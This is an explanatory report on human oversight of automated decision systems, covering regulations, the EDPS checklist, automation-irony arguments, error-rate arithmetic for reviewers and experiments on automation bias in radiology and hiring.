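The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, requires federal agencies to stop using a "high-impact" AI system if they can't meet the minimum practices for it, unless they obtain a waiver. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must train and assess the people who operate such systems, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal.

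Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. An AI agent may take hundreds of small steps, and people asked to approve each one soon approve out of habit. The authority advises organisations to require approval at chosen checkpoints, such as payments or data deletion, and to present each request in a form the approver can understand. It also recommends regular audits of whether the oversight still works.

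The EU's code of practice for providers of the most capable general-purpose models divides responsibility for severe, large-scale risks into four parts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Providers have to say who holds each responsibility and give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. "Oversight" here concerns how a company manages its risks, so a provider could fill all four roles without having anyone review the model's outputs.

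ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities and authorities, make sure staff are competent and evaluate how its management system performs. It is not yet a European standard. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists January 2028 as the publication date for the European version, a month after the first high-risk duties begin.

More specific ISO work is still at the draft stage. ISO/IEC DIS 42105, a guidance document on human oversight, covers human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation. It reached the enquiry stage on 24 November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and German comments closed in February 2026. A working group has prepared a first draft of an ISO/IEC standard on how organisations should implement human-machine teaming. A proposed ISO/IEC framework of concepts and design principles for such teams went to a ballot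 in November 2024.

### Twelve assumptions that can fail

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, examined what these texts take for granted and set out twelve flawed assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper covers any system that automates decisions, with or without AI, and defines oversight as effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes.

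Two of the assumptions concern the technology. Organisations assume that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand control to a person when it meets something unusual. But a system may have no way to hand over control, even when its uncertainty is high. The EDPS says a welfare system, for example, should alert an official when an applicant's income records conflict with the income they declared. At the bank, the handover aim that Gaube and colleagues describe depends on this kind of design, because an officer can't take over a case that the model never refers.

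Seven more concern the way people and systems interact:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.
- Operators have the authority to decide.
- People and machines together work better than either alone.
- Operators have suitable means to override the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for the system's shortcomings.

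In Poland's public employment service, several of these failed at once. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but a better override button would have changed little. They had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

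The EDPS says that where operators rely heavily on a system that only makes recommendations, the deployer should presume that the decision is automated and apply oversight accordingly. Explanations may not solve the problem, because a coherent explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing and often does not reveal that a case is outside the system's competence.

The last three assumptions are that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have "fitting intentions", meaning they are committed to reducing the risks for the people affected. The third adds the most to the legal texts, because an employer can provide the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires and still pay or promote people for not using them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According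 to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

These cases show that each assumption can fail, which is strong evidence against assuming that a human check works. They are only weak evidence that such checks usually fail, since the EDPS chose many of them because something had gone wrong. A review of successful overrides might look quite different. The EDPS wants organisations to improve oversight, and calls for standard frameworks and metrics to assess how well it performs.

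### The EDPS checklist

In May 2026 the EDPS turned the paper into a list of controls, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance, but it covers an overseer's daily work much more concretely than the AI Act does.

The EDPS's measures on time include a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and rest periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. The EDPS does not propose a number of cases, and a single number would be unlikely to suit both visa files and payroll errors. Each institution has to set its own quota, but then it can't raise the pace without someone noticing that the quota has changed. The hospital's specification in the previous example had no quota.

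Operators need a formal mechanism to "stop the line", or pause or halt the whole system, when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. Article 14 requires a way to stop the machine, and protection against reprisal probably determines whether operators use it on a busy day. The checklist also includes a documented way to resolve disagreements between overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence.

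High-stakes decisions also need more than one overseer, working independently. The EDPS's 2025 paper describes two ways to arrange this. A second person can review the first one's decision, or both can assess the case without knowing the other's answer. The second arrangement avoids the risk that the first judgement will influence the next, which the AI Act's biometric rule does not rule out.

Several controls produce evidence about whether the check works. The EDPS wants institutions to record and analyse every override, measure reaction times, and report indicators such as the error-detection rate to management. It also suggests auditing a sample of decision logs, for example 10%. A 10% sample of the bank's 1,000 recommendations would contain only about ten wrong ones, too few for a precise estimate, and someone would still have to identify them.

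Injecting anomalies avoids part of this difficulty. The institution inserts simulated errors into the work, so it knows the right answers, and records how accurately and quickly operators respond. The EDPS limits these exercises to situations where they harm neither operators' performance nor the people whose cases are under review. The results depend on how closely the simulated errors resemble real ones, which an institution may not know in advance.

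The checklist also includes periodic tests in which operators make decisions without the system. These tests can show whether people are losing skills they need when the system fails. They can also provide the human baseline that the hospital lacked, if the test cases are similar enough to those operators handle with the system.

### When a system needs rescuing too often

The EDPS also limits what oversight can justify. If a system needs frequent human intervention to function correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS considers this a sign of deficient design. The institution should not put such a system into production until it has properly mitigated the risks.

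The EDPS rule changes the argument about residual risk. If a bank relies heavily on officers to review its refusals, that is a reason to fix the model first. The 2025 paper explains why: faulty systems often make subtle errors that even trained people miss, and organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect someone to catch its mistakes later.

The rule is hard to apply because the number of interventions is a poor measure of how many the system needs. In the earlier example, 100 of the model's 1,000 recommendations were wrong. Officer B corrected only 20 of them, so a bank that counted correct overrides would conclude that 2% of recommendations needed intervention, when 10% did. Counting all overrides would give 8%, but 60 of those 80 overrides were mistaken. The rule works properly only if the institution measures the system's errors independently of its overseers, because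 otherwise the system looks safer when its overseers are less attentive.

"Frequent" also needs a sensible interpretation. A welfare system designed to refer every complicated case to an official is doing what the EDPS recommends, so it would be odd to treat those referrals as failures. Severity matters too, because a system that needs human intervention only once a year might be unacceptable if missing that one case could kill someone. The EDPS leaves it to institutions to set a limit, which would have to account for both frequency and severity.

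### How the texts compare

In the table, "time" means a limit on workload or an explicit requirement to allow enough time for review. "Effectiveness" means measuring whether the human check works, rather than testing the AI system or auditing the organisation's paperwork.

| Text | Named roles | Competence | Authority | Information | Time | Effectiveness | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
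| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Assigned overseers | Required | Required | Limits and means of interpretation | Not specified | No explicit measurement | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | In guidelines | In guidelines | All relevant data, in guidelines | Not specified | Not required | Article binding, guidelines not |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required | Required | Required in general terms | Required in general terms | Not specified | Covers the management system | Voluntary, certifiable |
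| M-25-21 | Operators and accountable officials | Training and assessment | Intervention required | Enough to interpret output | Not specified | No specific measure | Binding on federal agencies, with waivers |
| California rules | Human reviewer | Must know how to use output | Must be able to change decision | Output and other relevant information | Not specified | Not required | Binding on covered businesses |
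| Singapore framework | Recommended | Training recommended | Approval at checkpoints | Understandable requests | Not specified | Regular audits recommended | Voluntary |
| NIST framework and Playbook | Included | Included | Suggested | Included | Not specified | Evaluation suggested | Voluntary |
| EDPS checklist | Included | Included | Includes protection from reprisal | Reasons and confidence scores | Quotas and rest periods | Error detection, reaction times and planted errors | Self-assessment for EU institutions |

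Most of the texts do not address how much time overseers have or how to measure whether their checks work. The EDPS checklist is the only text in the table that includes explicit workload limits, and no binding text explicitly requires measuring how many errors overseers catch. A bank could therefore give officer B the right training, information and formal authority, yet have no specific legal duty to find out that B's reviews add 40 wrong decisions to the model's 100.

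## Arguments for and against relying on a human check

Doubts about human checks are older than modern AI. By the early 1980s, engineers had automated much of the work in process plants and cockpits and left people to monitor it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this can enlarge problems with human operators, which engineers had hoped to eliminate.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

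A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the difficult ones. The operator also loses the routine work that kept their skills fresh. When the automatic system fails, an operator who is out of practice has to take over a process that is already going wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

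Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. For example, a loan officer who assessed applications by hand for ten years may immediately recognise an implausible income figure that a recruit who has only read the model's recommendations may miss.

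People who only monitor have a different difficulty, which is staying attentive. Vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

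Bainbridge's most important point for AI is that the person monitoring an automatic system has "an impossible task". An organisation installs the system because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But the organisation may have automated the decision because it considered that kind of judgement inadequate.

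That conclusion is too strong for many uses of AI. A loan officer who is a worse judge than the model overall can still help by catching some of its errors without overturning too many of its correct decisions. An officer with information the model lacks, such as a letter from an employer, may well manage this. Unlike a reactor, a loan file also doesn't change while someone reviews it, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. The argument applies most strongly to an officer who sees only the model's data and has four minutes per file.

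Bainbridge also suggested remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Designers could make systems fail obviously, and have them shut down automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. Bainbridge argued that nobody should build a plant if a failure would be too fast for people to respond, no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable.

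These remedies have limits, because simulations cannot include faults that nobody has thought of. The most successful systems, in which people rarely intervene, may also need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the idea of irony to human factors specialists themselves, who rely on training, procedures, design and yet more automation.

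Some regulators have nevertheless written such remedies into law. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe US rules for train control systems. Designers must guard against over-reliance and give the operator adequate warning before action is needed. Companies must also document their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. The bank could likewise record the share of wrong refusals it expects its officers to catch.

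### Four things a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions, all of which a person must meet for their oversight to be effective. The bank examples are invented.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How a loan officer can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The officer reverses a refusal, but the bank's software ignores the change |
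| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risks and what to do about them | The screen doesn't show that the income figure is two years old |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through | After six hours of similar files, the officer can no longer concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks while giving other interests their due | The officer dislikes a group of applicants and overrules the model to refuse them |

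A reviewer can fail the last condition without ill will. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the hiring system. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper.

Measures that help with one condition can damage another. For example, requiring officers to justify every override in writing may make them study the file more carefully. It may also lead an officer who has a sound doubt but cannot easily explain it to let a wrong output stand to avoid writing the report.

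The weak point of the four conditions is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave it vague on purpose, because what an overseer needs differs between a factory robot and an admissions tool. They count knowledge as sufficient if it lets the overseer achieve the relevant objectives. The conditions are therefore good for explaining why a check has failed, but less useful for showing that one works. A bank can confirm that its overseer knows enough only with a test of the kind NIST suggests.

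### When review reduces errors

Whether a human check reduces errors depends on three quantities: the share of AI outputs that are wrong (e), the share of those errors that the reviewer detects (d), and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides (f). In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or creates one.

The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the wrong outputs, which leaves errors of e(1 − d). The reviewer also spoils a share f of the correct outputs, which adds errors of (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore

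e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review it would be e, so review reduces errors only if

ed > (1 − e)f

The left side represents the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side represents the errors the reviewer adds. The following numbers are illustrative, not taken from a study, and assume 10,000 decisions and a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors.

| | e = 5%, f = 3% | e = 5%, f = 1% | e = 1%, f = 1% |
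|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Errors added | 285 | 95 | 99 |
| Wrong after review | 585 | 395 | 159 |

In the first column, a reviewer who wrongly reverses only 3 in 100 correct outputs adds more errors than they remove, because so many of the outputs are already correct. The reviewer breaks even at a false override rate of about 2.1% when the model is wrong in 5% of cases, and about 0.4% when it is wrong in 1%. The same reviewer can therefore be useful with a mediocre model and harmful with a good one, so a bank that improves its model should test its officers again.

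Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the first column, 200 of 485 overrides are right (41%), and in the second, 200 of 295 (68%). The bank can test for this by having experts re-examine a sample of overrides, which is easier than finding every error its officers missed. It still won't know how the refused loans would have turned out.

Organisations can also improve the result by choosing which cases people review. Suppose the model can identify the 1,000 cases in which it is least certain, and these contain 300 of its 500 errors. The officer from the first column would correct 120 of those errors and introduce 21 new ones, so the total would fall from 500 to 401 instead of rising to 585. This assumes that the officer is as good at the uncertain cases as at the rest, which Bainbridge gives some reason to doubt.

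Sterz and colleagues describe a refined version of this approach. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from it. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the proposed answers.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If C is the average harm from the errors that a reviewer corrects and K the average harm from those the reviewer adds, the condition becomes edC > (1 − e)fK. With the figures in the first column, and leaving aside the reviewer's pay, review is worthwhile if a corrected error would have done more than about 1.4 times as much harm as an added one. Radiologists would easily meet that condition if they caught 200 missed bleeds and ordered 285 needless follow-up scans, but not if they spared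 200 patients a needless scan by dismissing alarms and also dismissed 285 correct ones.

The two rates also tend to rise and fall together. Crootof and colleagues note that a classifier tuned to find more cancers will usually raise more false alarms. The same probably holds for people, so telling them to be more sceptical of the model may increase both d and f. Better information, however, can improve one rate without worsening the other.

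### Policies that assume the check works

Lawmakers have mostly not asked for these numbers. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 texts, comprising laws, proposals, guidance and documents on controversial risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the 41 requires an agency to test people and algorithm together before deployment.

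Green first argues that people can't do what these policies ask. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by having someone rubber-stamp them. Discretion doesn't help if officials overrule good advice and accept bad advice, as he finds they typically do. Policies on meaningful input usually want the reviewer to be able to disagree, understand the system and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that reviewers who can disagree often do so wrongly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that over-reliance persists even after training.

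The measured detection rates vary too much between tasks to support a universal claim. Green himself cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many errors of a screening tool. He says that how much oversight could improve is an open empirical question. Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed and point to other cases in which operators found a machine's errors. The research still supports the weaker claim that nobody should assume a check works without evidence from the task in question, and this is enough to undermine most of the 41 policies.

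Second, Green argues that these policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on the judges' discretion, and upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing.

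False reassurance can do damage even when the reviewer is good. Suppose a bank could reduce its model's error rate from 5% to 3% with another year's work, but launches the model now because officers will review the results. With the better reviewer from the second column, the bank makes 395 errors in 10,000 decisions, whereas the improved model would have made 300 without any review.

This argument depends on what the organisation would have done otherwise. Green shows how courts and agencies use human review to defend algorithms, but not how often they would have rejected or repaired the algorithm without that defence. Some would have used it with no review. Michigan's unemployment agency let its MIDAS system accuse people of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit later found that 93% of those accusations were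 wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still far too high, but the comparison is a reason not to remove people before something better is in place.

Green does not want to remove them either. He proposes that an agency justify its plans in two stages before it adopts an algorithm:

1. The agency explains in writing why the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people and the algorithm are to work together, it tests them together, starting with laypeople in a laboratory and moving on to practitioners. It also plans how to monitor them after launch.
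2. The public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval.

Green would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would leave it mainly to the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the remaining cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if tests show that it helps.

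The main drawback of this proposal is delay. Keeping decisions with people can also be unsafe, since officials can be biased and inconsistent, and Green accepts that algorithms sometimes predict better than officials do. Laboratory tests may also fail to reproduce the pressures of a real office. The proposal is still the most direct answer to the gap in the law, because it requires an organisation that presents a human check as a safeguard to produce the evidence for it.

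Green adds that even perfect oversight would not justify some uses of AI. If police face recognition is unjust because it extends surveillance, catching its mistakes makes the technology harder to oppose. Whether that is right depends on one's view of police surveillance, not on how many mistakes people catch.

### Who takes the blame

When a check fails, the person who performed it is usually the easiest to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator instead protects the technology by taking the blame for a system they had limited control over.

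Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off the backup pumps, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the readings operators relied on were misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite a recurring blockage. The designers and managers had created the conditions in which the operators made their mistakes, and had more time than the operators to think about those conditions.

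A person can be held responsible for outcomes they have little control over whenever an organisation automates most of a task but leaves that person with formal authority. Elish points out that US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now controls it for most of a flight. Similarly, coverage of a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 soon focused on the safety driver. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators rather than their own decisions to use and sell the system.

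Elish does not claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. When a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press coverage blamed the computer. Its operators could detect the fault only from patients' reports of pain, and by the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her argument doesn't show that operators are always innocent, or that their checks are useless.

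The four conditions help to separate fair from unfair blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Someone who could not have known about a fault, or could not have stopped it, does not meet that standard. Several people can meet it at once, so an officer's carelessness does not excuse a manager who set an impossible pace.

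In an experiment with a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An organisation that hopes to make people careful by holding them responsible therefore has to give them a real choice first.

### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

The arguments so far mostly assume that the reviewer's job is to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often fail to decide whether they want a reviewer for that purpose. They describe a trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which a lawmaker sees that algorithms are fast but rigid and people are slow but flexible, and adds a person to get the best of both. The combination can just as easily produce the worst of both, with a slow reviewer who adds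 bias to a consistent system and has no time to use judgement.

They distinguish nine roles that a person might have. The examples from the bank are again invented.

| Role | What the person does at the bank |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Reverses errors, allows for unusual circumstances or counteracts bias |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the model when it malfunctions |
| Justificatory | Gives applicants reasons for decisions |
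| Dignitary | Treats applicants as people and not as sets of data |
| Accountability | Answers for decisions, legally or morally |
| Stand-in | Shows that the bank has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slows lending down |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that the bank might otherwise cut |
| Interface | Enters details for applicants and explains the results |

The law should specify the human's role because each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached the result but may not need the power to change it. If the organisation only wants someone to absorb liability, that person needs no powers, which is a good reason to make organisations state the role openly.

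Specifying the human's role also makes weak arguments for keeping a human in the loop easier to spot. Professional bodies may say that their members must stay in the loop to catch errors when they also want to protect jobs. If the concern is error, a better algorithm might be the answer. Crootof and colleagues don't dismiss the aim of protecting jobs, but they want people to debate it openly.

One person can have several roles, and those roles may conflict. Adding a judge to a sentencing system might serve the defendant's dignity even if the judge predicts reoffending less accurately than the algorithm. A lawmaker could reasonably accept that loss of accuracy, but should know about it.

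### What a person can offer without catching errors

Suppose the bank tests its officers and finds that their overrides do more harm than good. It may still have reasons to involve them.

**Dignity** is the reason for a human check that depends least on accuracy. In its strong form, the argument is that a machine's decision on an important matter reduces a person to data, however accurate it is, while a human decision shows respect. A related legal argument is about equality. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply, which a machine cannot be. Both arguments hold even if human reviewers catch few errors, but they fail if the review is a formality, because an officer who never reads the file shows the applicant no respect. Some scholars reject the strong form as outdated,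 and an applicant may reasonably prefer an accurate machine to an attentive officer who makes the wrong decision.

**Contestability** means that people can object to a decision and have someone reconsider it. It can work even if officers are bad at finding errors by themselves, because the applicant points to the alleged error and may bring new evidence. Errors are also likely to be more common among contested decisions, so reviewing them is more likely to do more good than harm. The officer needs the power to change the result. Green adds that such a right helps only those who know about it and can use it, often after the harm has occurred, so it can't replace an accurate system.

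**Legitimacy** is a less straightforward argument for a human check. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. A human presence might therefore make a decision seem more legitimate even if the person adds nothing. A bank misleads applicants if it uses its officers' reviews to reassure them about accuracy while knowing that the reviews do more harm than good.

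**Knowledge of context** is mostly a way to correct errors, so it fails as a reason for human review when officers don't use what they know. It can still justify a narrower human role. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that estimates an operation's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can correct the estimate without being better at statistics than the system. A bank could likewise limit overrides to cases where the officer knows a relevant fact that the model did not have.

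**The ability to stop a system** can also remain useful when people miss individual errors, because a breakdown is easier to notice than a single plausible mistake. An officer who misses most wrong refusals may still see that the model has refused everyone since noon. Bainbridge's warnings apply fully here, so the officer needs alarms, practice and a way to do the work without the system. Being able to stop the system does not help with errors too subtle or scattered to look like a breakdown.

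**Responsibility** is only partly a good reason to rely on a human check. Without a person in charge, harm may occur for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) traces the idea of "meaningful human control" to attempts to close such responsibility gaps by asking how much influence and awareness a person should have. Crootof and colleagues write that it may be legitimate to hold the person in the loop responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An officer who can't detect the model's errors can still be responsible for listening to applicants and passing on their objections, but the managers who chose the model, set the pace and saw the test results are responsible for the errors.

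## Controlled experiments on people checking AI

Experimenters usually know which of the AI's outputs are wrong, sometimes because they planted the errors, whereas a bank rarely learns this about its own model. Experimenters can therefore count how many errors people catch and how many correct outputs people wrongly change. They can also have some people do the same task without AI, which provides the human baseline that the hospital in the CT example lacked. Many experiments only compare people working with and without AI, so they measure how well people do with AI on average, but not what people do when the AI is wrong.

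### People, AI and the two together

The usual benchmark is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The participants included doctors, students and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay.

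People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The improvement over people alone was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores) and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

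| Experiments | People with AI against the better partner (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

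The last two rows matter most for oversight. One set of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. That would support Bainbridge's doubts about having people check a system that outperforms them.

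When a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two working alone, the person may still have caught many errors but spoiled even more correct outputs. The average predicts little about any particular workplace, because almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments, not chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of overseeing advanced AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

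### Newer models, similar losses

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for new papers, read them, extract the figures and update the results on a schedule. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

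The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Without eight outliers, the loss shrinks to −0.20. The estimate is too uncertain to show that the loss has grown since 2024, but there is no sign that more capable models have removed it.

Two of the findings have changed. In 2024, neither explanations nor a division of labour made a significant difference, and only three experiments had given people and AI separate parts of a task. In the new analysis, people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations. When people and AI divided the work, their combined performance also improved relative to whichever did better alone. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments with a division of labour may differ from the others in many ways. Still, they suggest that people could do separate parts of a task instead of checking the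 AI's work. For example, a radiologist who handles the scans that a tool can't read contributes something even if they are poor at spotting the tool's mistakes.

People who use a chatbot can also question its answer, which most participants in the earlier experiments could not do. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. Working alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised them by an estimated 16. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself.

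The same method gave a very different result in another experiment, where 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply to it. The advice helped them where the AI was right, but they did worse than people working alone on every item that the AI got wrong.

This comparison suggests that conversation protects people from an AI system's errors, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and AI systems. People who conversed with the AI still switched from a right answer to a wrong one on about 9% of tasks with GPT-4o and 12% with Llama. The result on fixed advice is probably more relevant to oversight. A loan officer who receives a finished recommendation is in the same position as those 1,621 people, unless the bank's system lets the officer question the model.

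### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Averages like these don't show what happens when an AI system is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

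| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is an error-detection rate. Even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The effect sizes were between 0.93 and 0.97 on a measure with a maximum of 1, so the gap between the two columns was very consistent. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than more experienced readers to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

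In the left-hand column, radiologists of every level departed from nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. By the error formula, about 38% of the inexperienced readers' ratings in the set of 40 would be wrong, as would about 29% of the very experienced readers' ratings. The suggestions themselves were wrong 30% of the time, so even the very experienced readers would barely improve on them.

The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done without one. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), includes that comparison. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it.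 Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

False findings can therefore cause errors that people would not have made alone. It is less clear how much experience protects people. Experience seems to have fully protected the best readers of brain scans, but there were only 30 readings in each group. Very experienced mammogram readers still followed many wrong suggestions.

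### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong finding that a radiologist can see on a scan, because it may not be visible in any single decision. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-stage experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discrimination.

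First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They did sums for five minutes, to represent work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict the applicants' performance. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among other details, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model used neither characteristic.

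Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The researchers told them whether relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and those with AI earned no more than those without it.

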